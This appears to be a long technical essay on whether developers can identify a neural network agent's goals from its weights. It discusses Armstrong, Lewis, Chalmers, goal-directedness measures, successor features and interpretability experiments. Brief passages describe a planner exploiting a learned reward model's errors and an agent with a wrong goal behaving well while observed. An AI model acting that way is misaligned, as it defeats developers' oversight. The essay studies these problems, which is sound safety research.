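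Some theorists treat an agent's goals and expectations as the same thing. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) represents an agent as a single probability distribution over outcomes and defines the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of its probability. An agent that likes cats, on this model, is one that assigns a high probability to seeing itself stroke a cat. This suits the paper's aim of studying how several such agents combine into one, but the model can't distinguish an agent that hopes for an outcome from one that merely expects it.

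An observer of a very capable agent may do better to assume that the agent's beliefs are accurate. If it rains on one day in three, an agent that has watched the weather for years probably gives rain a probability of about 1/3, so the observer should choose the first description of the umbrella carrier. The assumption works best when the observer has good records of how often things happen. It is much less useful for an event that can happen only once, such as the success of an untried plan, because the observer has no frequency to compare with the agent's belief. An agent that takes a large risk on such a plan may think it likely to succeed or may care very little about failure.

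## Why seeing every parameter does not label the goal

The developers of a neural network can read every weight, record every activation and rerun the network on any input. This gives them much more evidence than behaviour alone, and they can use it to answer some questions that behaviour leaves open. But the weights and activations are not labelled, so the developers still have to work out which of them, if any, make up the agent's goal.

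### Behaviour, algorithm and labels

In a later blog post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of the policy, enough to predict the agent's output in any circumstances. *White-box* knowledge is knowledge of the algorithm that produces the output, including its modules and how information flows between them. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels for what the modules do or mean, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". A commenter compared white-box knowledge to having a robot's source code with every variable and function name replaced by a random string. A reader could run the program line by line and see which module calls which, but would not know where to find the robot's preferences.

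An observer who has only the policy must choose among many algorithms that would produce it. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide to that choice. Developers of a trained network can skip this step because they already have the algorithm. They still have to get from the algorithm to the labels, and Armstrong argues that simplicity is not enough for that step.

Armstrong's diagram of an agent shows why. Observations feed into two boxes, "beliefs" and "preferences", and arrows run from both to an "action selector", which produces the action. The beliefs and preferences boxes have the same arrows going in and out, so if we erase the labels, the diagram doesn't show which is which. It doesn't fix the size of the boxes either. We can shrink beliefs and preferences until they only pass information along, and enlarge the action selector until it contains everything else in the agent. This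 labelling is simpler than the sensible one because it doesn't require specifying the boundaries between three large modules. It is almost the same as the planner that ignores its reward function, and the other two absurd pairs correspond to a preferences box that contains nearly everything.

The cleaning robot that compares fast work with slow work might have one module that outputs 0.9, 0 and 0.1 for working fast, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for working slowly. Another module might output 10, 0 and −40 in both cases. The selector multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and picks the action with the higher total. Most people would label the first module's outputs as beliefs about a clean floor, a dirty floor and a broken vase, because they are never negative, add up to 1 and depend on the action. But training does not force a network to store beliefs in that form. As with the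 umbrella carrier, the robot would behave identically if its network stored 1 instead of 0.1, and −4 instead of −40, for the broken vase. An observer with access to the activations can see which version the network computes. In the altered version, though, the list for fast work is 0.9, 0 and 1, and the last entry could be either an exaggerated belief about the danger to the vase or an accurate belief multiplied by how much vases matter.

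To rule out bad labellings, an observer has to add assumptions about what the labels mean, which Armstrong calls *structural assumptions*. A weak one is that the arrows must run as they do in the original diagram. This excludes arbitrary labels and most arbitrary boundaries, but it allows both the swap and the oversized selector. A stronger one is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. To apply it, an observer could feed the agent a long series of observations and measure how much the contents of each box change. If only one box changes much, it is the better candidate for beliefs. The assumption also counts against the oversized selector, because a preferences box that merely passes on observations changes as fast as they do. A preferences box that never changes and affects nothing would still satisfy the assumption, so the observer would also have to require that preferences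 affect what the agent does.

No single assumption of this kind is reliable. For example, hunger comes and goes several times a day, while the belief that Paris is the capital of France can last a lifetime. For humans, Armstrong would add many more assumptions, such as that sudden changes in preferences accompany personal crises, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. People have to supply these judgements explicitly, because observing the agent reveals at most its algorithm. A few such judgements may be enough for a learning system to infer the rest of human psychology and divide a brain into plausible modules. But preferences, beliefs and biases may be so entangled that even a large number of examples cannot separate them.

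One commenter suggested, as a reason for optimism, that an AI system might find it useful to separate aims from skills. When two hockey teams switch ends, for example, this separation makes it much easier to describe what happens next. The reply was that humans find the division simple because they have a ready-made theory of mind, and that an agent without one may find other divisions simpler. Only experiments can show which view is right.

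Another commenter doubted that there need be anything to label. Suppose the algorithm has parameters *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and so on, and

$$\text{preferences}=f(a,b,c,d,\dots)$$

where only people who study the agent ever compute *f*. In that case no module corresponds to the preferences. The discussion produced a technical answer, which is that one can always write another algorithm with the same behaviour that calculates the preferences and immediately deletes them. This doesn't help someone who wants to know how a particular network works. It is more useful to point out that a quantity can be real even if no part of the system computes it. No molecule in a gas computes the temperature, which depends on the motion of all of them, yet temperature is not a matter of opinion. Physicists use it because pressure, melting and the flow of heat depend on it in regular ways. An observer of a network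 may likewise have to look for a function of its parameters, and would need a reason to prefer that function to the countless others that anyone could compute from the same numbers.

### Radical interpretation

Philosophers have studied the same problem in people. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the masses, charges and interactions of his particles. From these facts, the observer has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means by his words. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how someone could do this in practice. He assumes that two physically identical people must have the same beliefs and desires.

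Lewis proposes six constraints on the solution, drawn from common-sense psychology. Four concern Karl's language, and the other two concern his beliefs and desires. The *rationalization principle* requires these beliefs and desires to give Karl good reasons for what he does, so that each action has the highest expected utility available to him. The *principle of charity* requires Karl to believe and desire roughly what we would if we had lived his life.

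Rationalization alone leaves most of the ambiguity, because a reward function that favours whatever Karl does also makes him rational. Charity removes much of it. For example, we can reject the account on which a smoker detests everything she does, since we would not have such desires in her place. Charity is harder to justify for a trained network. Lewis bases it on the idea that Karl and the rest of us share, at least approximately, a way of learning from evidence and a system of basic values. A network has not had a human life, and its observers often want to find out whether it shares human values, so they cannot start by assuming that it does.

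Lewis accepted some indeterminacy, since perhaps no interpretation fits all the constraints perfectly and several compromises are equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But if someone proved that two different interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires both fit perfectly, he would conclude that a constraint was missing. He offered this as a credo, without proof. It implies that the observer has left out a constraint in the case of the reversed planner and reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They would agree, and their normative assumptions are meant to supply what is missing.

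Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later added that the right interpretation of Karl also depends on others of his kind. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state means that register 17 holds a particular number. If a defect in one calculator prevents the state from having its normal effects, we still say that the number is in register 17, because that is what the state means in that model. On this view, even a complete description of one system may leave out something that its states' meaning depends on. The view is hard to apply to trained networks, because nobody decided what their units would mean, as engineers did for the calculator's states, and two networks of the same design may use the same unit for different things. Lewis admits that it can be unclear which kind a system belongs to, and that its attitudes are then indeterminate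 wherever the possible kinds give conflicting interpretations.

Donald Davidson named the problem of radical interpretation in 1973. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour alone, while Lewis's has all the physical facts. Chalmers adds a version for AI, *computational interpretation*, which starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus relevant facts about its environment. Nobody could carry out Lewis's exercise on a real person, but developers have nearly all the computational facts about their networks.

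Chalmers wants researchers to build a *thought logger*, which would list an AI system's attitudes as it works. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Finding the concepts that are active in a network is not enough, because the same concepts can occur in opposite thoughts. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying a whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have the goal of causing one.

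Chalmers also distinguishes lasting attitudes from current ones. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep. He suggests that a network's weights encode its lasting attitudes, while its activations encode its current ones. An observer who monitors only the activations may therefore miss a goal that the present input does not activate. The weights would contain that goal, along with everything else the network can do.

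Many theories of how internal states get their meaning appeal to *information*, *use* or both. Under information principles, a state represents dirt if it reliably occurs when dirt is present. Under use principles, its meaning depends on what the system does with it. Information is better evidence of beliefs than of goals, since a cleaning robot's goal of a clean floor may be most active when the floor is dirty. For goals, Chalmers cites the familiar use principle that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. An observer who applies this principle must already know the system's beliefs, the same difficulty that arose with Alice's poker hand. Access to the activations may help, because if an observer can establish some beliefs from the information that internal states carry, those beliefs can be held fixed while the observer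 works out the desires.

### What a goal would have to be

Whether a thought logger has a fact to record depends on what goals are. Many philosophers think a goal is an internal representation with a certain causal role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, cite Jerry Fodor's version, in which beliefs and desires have meanings, have causal powers and mostly behave as common-sense psychology predicts. They find a clear case in *language agents*, programs that store their observations and aims as sentences and use a language model to plan. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had a description that included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the residents and asked what activities they would like. Anyone can read that goal in a text file, but the language model that acts on it is still a network without labels.

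*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that control rational behaviour and combine with knowledge about the world. To look for this combination in animals, experimenters let a rat learn where to find water in a maze, then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little training, they take this as evidence that it had a goal and not just a habit. Abel and Ho also point out that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, so an observer who finds a 7 in a network cannot interpret it without knowing the agent's preferences.

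If goals are internal representations, a thorough search of a network should either find its goal or show that it has none. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that different networks can implement the same goal in very different ways. A classifier they trained on raw weights could not tell which of two tasks simple networks had learned. But each network could still represent its goal in its own way, just as two computers can store the same number in different places. A more serious problem is that an agent may reliably reach an outcome without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brains tracked their progress through a task, and infer that a mouse need not explicitly represent its goal to reach it. On the representational account, an agent like that would have no goal, however reliably it succeeded.

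An agent's environment also makes its goal harder to label. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Nothing inside the mouse represents cheese, so its goal seems to depend partly on what the yellow things around it are. Chalmers suggests that observers often need only *narrow content*, the part of a state's meaning that depends solely on the system's internals. For the mouse, that would be "something yellow", which also better predicts what it will do when it meets a block of yellow plastic.

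On Daniel Dennett's account, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, whether or not the system represents those goals internally. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a measure by defining a decision *D* as goal-directed with respect to a utility function *U* to the extent that we can predict *D* well by assuming it is optimising *U*.

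Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, each half the time, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Its supposed utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse may be pursuing cheese imperfectly, so the method considers every level of success that a mouse could have and takes the most random policy at each level. In this example, these policies have the form

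$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]\big)}$$

where *s* is the position of the cheese and *d* the mouse's move. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and a higher β makes it more reliable. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is the amount by which the best of these policies predicts the mouse better than a coin toss does:

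$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\pi_\beta(D\mid S)-\log\tfrac12\Big]$$

The best fit is β = log 2, which reproduces the probability of 0.8. The score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log ½, or about −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance. This would separate the two mice, but only by assuming that agents do better than chance at getting what they want. The reversed planner and reward function violate that assumption, so the adjustment would exclude them by stipulation.

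When the utility function is unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world, widening the target area from one square to as many as four and computing an optimal policy each time. As the target grew, the score for the true reward function fell, because more policies do well when the target is large, but the score for the best function in the class stayed high. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the true reward function does. The goal that best predicted the policy was therefore narrower than the reward function the policy was optimal for.

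The observer's choice of variables affects the score too. If the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because the function can reward exactly what the agent does. If the observer fails to measure something the agent is steering towards, the score can be misleadingly low.

On the predictive account, an agent's goal is a fact about its behaviour across a range of situations, described in terms of certain variables, and no particular part of the network has to contain it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, object that a system with the wrong internal goal may behave well for as long as that is useful to it, and that an agent may fail through lack of ability. They therefore also decode the agent's beliefs about its surroundings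 and judge its moves against those beliefs. A defender of the predictive account can fairly reply that the relevant behaviour includes what the agent would do when nobody is watching, but observers rarely have a sample of that behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues accept that reverse-engineering a network might identify its goals in a way that still holds when circumstances change.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system. In their view, measuring it shows only how well a formal model chosen by the observer fits the system. On this account, there is no goal to read off until someone has chosen how to describe the agent. For example, a mouse that goes to some cheese might want that piece or any piece, to eat it now or keep it for later, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour fits all of these goals. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather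 study how agents' behaviour develops in realistic simulations than try to detect or define goals.

Some descriptions of the goal are still better than others. Many of these finer distinctions correspond to situations in which the candidate goals lead to different actions, and a network's weights determine what it would do on any given input. For example, they determine whether the mouse would wait for tomorrow's cheese, regardless of whether an observer chooses to ask. When two descriptions agree about every action, as the reversed planner and reward function do with the originals, choosing between them requires an assumption that isn't in the weights.

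## How training stores goals in terms of learned features

An agent's design affects how much its trained weights mix its goals with its knowledge of the world. Some agents store a single number for each action, some keep predictions and preferences in separate lists, and some simulate the results of their plans and score them. The last two designs have a place for the goal, but an observer cannot understand what is stored there without understanding the features the agent has learned.

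### One number for each action

The simplest design has no separate goal and no separate world model. For each state *s* and action *a*, the agent stores an *action value* *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. It then picks the action with the highest value. The correct values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

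$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The probabilities *P* describe the environment, and the rewards *R* describe what training favours. The equation multiplies them and adds up the results, and the agent stores only the total. In *Q-learning*, a standard training method, the agent never estimates *P* or *R* separately. After each move, it adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of the best next action, then shifts the stored value a little towards that sum. When a neural network computes the values, training adjusts its weights to reduce the difference between its output and that sum.

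Suppose a robot assigns a value of 5 to opening a drawer, which ends its task. Training produces this same value whether the drawer contains a battery worth 10 half the time or always contains a battery worth 5.

Action values also make it hard to distinguish terminal goals from instrumental ones. In the three-room corridor, where only entering room C brings a reward, the move from A to B has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 because it leads to C.

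An observer who can read all the action values is nevertheless better off than one who sees only the policy. If the observer knows how the environment works, the Bellman equation can be solved for the expected reward:

$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

For the move from A to B this gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and for the move from B to C it gives 10. The observer can also rule out the shaped reward function that produces the same behaviour, because an agent trained on it would store values of 9 and 0 for these two moves. But the observer has to supply *P*, which the agent does not store. Someone who wrongly thinks the drawer always contains a battery will conclude that the robot values batteries at 5. Nobody knows *P* exactly for a robot in a city, as developers do for a board game. The calculation also assumes that training has finished and that the stored values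 are correct, so any error in those values becomes an error in the inferred reward.

Stored values can also go out of date. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment on how well people cope with this. Participants first saw two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward, say 10 for A1–A2–A3 and 1 for B1–B2–B3. They then saw the sequences again from the second stimulus on, with one of two changes. Some saw the rewards swapped, so A2–A3 now led to 1 and B2–B3 to 10. Others saw the third stimuli swapped, so A2 led to B3 and its reward of 1, and B2 led to A3 and its reward of 10. Finally, all the participants chose between A1 and B1.

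After either change, B1 is the better choice, but a simple Q-learning agent would still choose A1. It has learned new values for A2 and B2 but has not returned to A1 or B1, so their values remain 10 and 1. An observer who did not know this history might conclude that the agent preferred the smaller reward. The new values for A2 and B2 are also the same after both changes, although one affected what the stimuli were worth and the other what followed them.

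### A short list of preferences

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a way of storing predictions apart from rewards, the *successor representation*. It describes each state by the states that the agent can expect to visit afterwards. *Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. Let *r* be the list of rewards for all states and *T* the table of probabilities that the agent, following its current policy, moves from one state to another. The list *V* of the states' values is then

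$$V=r+\gamma Tr+\gamma^2T^2r+\dots=(I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\dots)\,r=Mr$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The table *M* contains the predictions, namely how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits counting for less. If the rewards change, an agent that has stored *M* can calculate the new values immediately. It would choose B1 after the rewards changed places. It would still choose A1 after the third stimuli changed places, because its predictions for A1 would be out of date.

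Real environments have too many states for such a table. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced states with a list of features φ, such as the number of diamonds and the amount of gold that a robot collects in one step. A list of weights **w** says how much each feature is worth, so that the reward for a step is φ·**w**, the sum of each feature times its weight. (These weights describe a task and are not the weights of a whole network.) The action values are then

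$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{w},\qquad \psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{i\ge0}\gamma^i\,\phi_{t+i+1}\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big]$$

The *successor features* ψ give the discounted sum of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* and then follows policy π. They satisfy a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, so an agent can learn them by the usual methods.

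This is the best case for separating a goal from knowledge of the world. The robot at the drawer would store the expected number of batteries separately from the value of each battery, so an observer could tell whether it expects 0.5 batteries worth 10 each or 1 battery worth 5. The goal is also easy to replace. Barreto and colleagues compare **w** to the tastes of an animal that wants water when it is thirsty and food when it is hungry. Suppose a mining robot expects 3 diamonds and 1 unit of gold if it goes left, and 1 diamond and 4 units of gold if it goes right. With **w** = (1, 0), it values only diamonds and goes left. Changing **w** to (0, 1) makes it value only gold and go right, without further learning.

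The separation is incomplete, however, because ψ is specific to a policy that the agent learned while pursuing some goal. A robot that has only looked for gold has learned what its gold-seeking routes lead to. If someone changes **w** to favour diamonds, the robot can work out which of those routes yields the most diamonds, but it may know nothing about a mine it never had a reason to visit. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found the same dependence in learned features. Barreto and colleagues reduce the problem by storing successor features for several policies and choosing the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. If the estimates are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good as each stored policy. They also prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for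 the new task, and this limit is lower when the new **w** is close to one for which the agent already has a good policy.

#### The same goal in different features

The list **w** is short and easy to read, but it can't be interpreted without the features. Suppose a second robot uses two different features, diamonds plus gold and diamonds minus gold. To value only diamonds, it needs **w** = (½, ½), since half the sum plus half the difference is the number of diamonds.

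| Route | Diamonds, gold | Value with **w** = (1, 0) | Sum, difference | Value with **w** = (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3, 1 | 3 | 4, 2 | 3 |
| Right | 1, 4 | 1 | 5, −3 | 1 |

The two robots make the same predictions and have the same preferences, but the numbers in **w** differ. Robots with the same **w** can also have different preferences. If the second robot had **w** = (1, 0), like the first, it would value diamonds and gold equally and go right.

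In general, take any invertible matrix *A* and replace the features φ by *A*φ. The successor features become *A*ψ, and the same goal has the weights

$$\mathbf{w}'=(A^{-1})^\top\mathbf{w},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \mathbf{w}'\cdot A\psi=\mathbf{w}^\top A^{-1}A\,\psi=\mathbf{w}\cdot\psi$$

The transformed pair gives every action the same value as the original. If the training objective only measures how well φ·**w** predicts the reward, it scores both pairs equally.

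Such a change is harmless if the observer knows what the features are, like giving a distance in miles instead of kilometres. An observer who didn't know could show the second robot a diamond and then some gold. Both features would rise for the diamond and the second would fall for the gold, so the observer could convert (½, ½) back to (1, 0). This works because the robot's features are simple combinations of diamonds and gold, which are concepts the observer already has. Learned features may not be simple combinations of anything the observer has a word for.

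Barreto and colleagues tested both kinds of feature. Their agent moved through four rooms, collecting objects of three classes whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps. One version had features that predicted the rewards exactly, and other versions learned their own features during the first 20 of 250 tasks. Every version earned more than twice the average return of a rival method that also reused old policies. The versions with learned features seemed to perform well sooner than the one with exact features, perhaps because the learned features were active almost everywhere and so gave the agent more to learn from. If so, features that help an agent learn may be harder for people to interpret, because a feature that is active almost everywhere does not pick out one kind of object.

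The choice of features also limits which goals **w** can express. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that features chosen in advance may miss important aspects of the environment. A robot whose features do not distinguish gold from gravel cannot have a goal that concerns gold alone. A preference for a moderate amount of something is also hard to express, because a weighted sum can only favour more or less of each feature. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) gives the example of a reward that peaks when a feature equals a particular value *a* and falls off on either side, which a weighted sum may represent with a large error.

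Adding features solves this problem but can move the goal out of **w**. Barreto and colleagues note that their formula can express any reward function, because one of the features could be the reward itself. **w** is then 1 for that feature and 0 for the rest, whatever the agent's goal is. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, similarly use the rewards of several training tasks as the features. They show that these rewards can express every goal the original features could, provided the tasks are varied enough. The successor features are then ordinary action values for the training tasks, which mix goals and beliefs as before.

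### A learned utility function over learned states

An agent can also plan, using a world model to simulate the results of different plans and a utility function to score them. In principle, a designer could write the utility function by hand and combine it with any world model. Millidge, in an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that this is impractical for complex goals in the real world, and that capable agents will have to learn their utility functions.

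The argument concerns what a hand-written function would take as its input. Suppose the goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in the far future. If the function scores the agent's observations, the designer must know what an enormous number of paperclips would look like to the agent's sensors. The agent would also get credit only for the paperclips it could see, so it would lose utility whenever it looked away to make more. A new or broken camera could disrupt the function altogether.

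The function could instead score the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world. This estimate can include paperclips that are out of sight, and it need not change when the sensors do. But the designer would have to know in advance how a future superintelligence will represent paperclips, which is the difficulty Hibbard faced. The function could also break later if the agent's ontology changed. Millidge therefore expects designers to train a function *u*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), with learned parameters θ, on examples of states and their scores.

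Millidge does not claim to prove that a hand-written function is impossible, and the argument has clear exceptions. In chess and Go, the rules fix both the ontology and the goal, so a programmer can write down what counts as winning. Even then, a program that cannot search to the end of the game has to score unfinished positions. Deep Blue scored chess positions with a hand-written formula, while AlphaGo scored Go positions with a learned network. A commenter also objected to Millidge's use of AIXI as the model of an agent with a built-in utility function, since AIXI receives its rewards as an input.

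A designer might also write the utility function in human concepts, much as Hibbard proposed, and leave the agent to match them to its internal states. Millidge considers this much the same as learning the utility function, with an extra step, though it might make the result more consistent. The choice matters for stating a goal from outside the agent, because people could read at least half of the specification if it were written in human concepts.

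A learned utility function over learned states has the same ambiguity as **w**, in a more general form. Suppose that one agent represents the state of the world by a list of numbers *z*, and another represents the same information by *z′* = *g*(*z*), where *g* is any reversible transformation. The second agent has the same preferences as the first if its utility function is

$$u'(z')=u\big(g^{-1}(z')\big)$$

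The parameters of *u′* may look nothing like those of *u*. Training can also influence the states themselves. As Zhu points out, a world model need only reproduce the properties of reality that matter for its purpose. If developers train a world model partly to predict rewards, those rewards will affect which distinctions it makes.

#### How planning exploits errors

A learned utility function is reliable only for states that resemble its training examples. Planning makes this worse because the planner searches for the highest-scoring plan and cannot distinguish plans with good results from plans that *u*<sub>θ</sub> overestimates. Millidge describes the planner as an adversary of the reward model, since it is often easier to find a strange state that the model scores too highly than to do the task.

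Suppose the best ordinary plan has a utility of 10, which the model estimates correctly. Some unusual plans have a true utility of 0, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5. If the planner considers ten unusual plans, the highest estimate among them will average about 8, so the planner will usually choose the ordinary plan. If it considers a thousand, that average rises to about 16, and the planner will almost always choose a worthless plan. The utility function is the same in both cases, but the more thorough search gives a worse result.

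Errors in the world model cause the same problem, even with a perfect utility function, because the planner may choose a plan whose good results exist only in the simulation. Designers can penalise plans that differ too much from the behaviour of an earlier, trusted policy. They can also have the utility model estimate its own uncertainty. Millidge suggests that an agent with a well-calibrated model would become nearly indifferent between actions in very unfamiliar situations, which would probably be safe.

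Millidge concludes that people could correct a learned utility function after deployment by giving it more examples. Millidge also suggests that the function might generalise about as well as the agent's other abilities, because all of them would come from similar networks and training methods, and that if the planner did exploit the function's errors, the result would be incoherent behaviour rather than the efficient pursuit of an alien goal. The claim about generalisation is doubtful because observations eventually contradict false predictions about the world, but nothing may contradict a false estimate of what is good unless someone supplies a score. Millidge concedes that a shortage of such data could make utility functions generalise worse than other abilities, but sees no clear evidence that this happens.

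Exploited errors also make it harder to say what the agent's goal is. The agent that chose the worthless plan got what it wanted if its goal is whatever *u*<sub>θ</sub> scores highly, but it made a mistake if *u*<sub>θ</sub> is its estimate of something else, such as what its developers would approve of. The parameters are the same in both cases. An observer would have to know how the agent treats its own scores to decide between them, for instance whether it looks for evidence that the scores are wrong.

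### Reading a world model by varying the goal

When an agent accepts goals on request, an observer can separate its beliefs from its goals by experiment. Richens and colleagues do this to extract a world model from the policy of an agent that is competent at many multi-step goals. They give the agent a series of either-or goals, and its choices show which option it treats as more likely to succeed.

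Suppose a worn switch turns on a lamp 70% of the time, and an observer wants to infer this probability from an agent's choices. The observer asks the agent to press the switch 100 times and to aim either for the lamp to light at most *r* times or for it to light more than *r* times. The two goals require different first moves, so the agent must choose between them at the start. When *r* is 50, a competent agent chooses "more than 50". When *r* is 90, it chooses "at most 90". As the observer raises *r* one step at a time, the agent changes its choice at 70, the median number of successes, so the observer estimates the probability as 70/100. A less reliable agent may change its choice too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

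Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random movement through it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The extracted world models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle goals with more steps *n*.

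The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes irreversible events, such as breaking a vase. The guarantee is weak for rare events, because an agent can pursue most goals competently without knowing whether something happens once in a thousand tries or once in a million. The theorem also doesn't show where in the network the world model is, or whether the agent uses it to plan.

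In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes extends the result to agents that act partly at random. Such an agent's chance of success must exceed half the best achievable chance by some margin, since otherwise it could choose between options by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. For example, the observer can ask for the lamp either to light three times in a row or to fail once. If the lamp lights 70% of the time, the first option has a probability of 0.34 and the second 0.3, so the agent should choose the first. If the first option required four successes, its probability would fall to 0.24, and the agent should choose the second.

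The extension to environments that the agent cannot fully observe is less impressive than it sounds. After its first move, the best policy in the proof acts at random until it has happened to make enough attempts. This works because the goals have no deadline, and Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if taking time were penalized. The goals also refer to the true states of the environment, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could succeed without knowing the underlying environment.

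The extracted model is also expressed in the experimenter's ontology, because the experimenter chooses the states used to phrase the goals, and the method returns the probabilities of moving between those states. An agent might represent the lamp differently and still place the right bets. The theorem therefore shows that the agent has the information, but not which features a learned utility function would use.

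No equivalent of this method is available for finding an agent's own fixed goal. The method works because an agent's choices depend on both its goal and its beliefs, and the experimenter changes the goal while the beliefs stay the same. To find an unknown goal this way, the experimenter would have to change the beliefs while the goal stays the same. Richens and colleagues note this symmetry with inverse reinforcement learning, which needs several environments to determine a reward function. But giving an agent new beliefs is much harder than giving it a new request. If the environment changes and the agent hasn't learned about the change, its choices will reflect its old beliefs. If learning about the change requires more training, that training may change the goal.

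When an agent is asked to light the lamp, anyone can measure its competence by counting how often it succeeds. But an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can't measure how well the agent achieves it, so the planner remains unknown too.

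## What experiments have read from networks

Researchers have recovered target squares, plans, whole programs and rankings of outcomes from trained networks. In nearly every case they supplied the terms for describing what they found, by choosing what to search for, labelling the network's inputs or writing the outcomes that a model had to compare. Such experiments can show that a network contains something that fits a description, but not that anyone could have got the description from the network.

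### Targets and plans in game-playing agents

In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues examined a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Its original developers had always put the cheese in or near the top-right corner during training. When they put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues had the weights and could run the network on any maze. They compared its activations with the cheese in different places and found eleven channels that tracked its position. (A *channel* is a grid of activations that roughly follows the layout of the image.)

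To check that the network used these channels, the researchers changed the activations while it ran. Raising a single activation in one channel often drew the mouse to the corresponding place in the maze. Subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese made the mouse behave much as if there were no cheese. Their control was only partial, since several channels carried the same information. They found circuits for the cheese but not for the corner.

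The researchers could talk about cheese because they knew what the yellow object in the image was. The channels show where the mouse is heading, but not whether it would prefer a distant piece of cheese to a nearby yellow block, or how long a detour it would make for either.

Some networks also represent the steps towards a target. In 2024, Erik Jenner, Shreyas Kapur and colleagues studied the chess program Leela Chess Zero, whose network can propose a move without an explicit search. They chose puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not, then replaced its activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. The proposed move often depended on the activations for the square where a piece would land two turns later. They also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. The probe predicted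 the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line of play.

The most detailed work on plans concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game without a built-in world model or planner. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activations did much better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed information not directly visible on the board.

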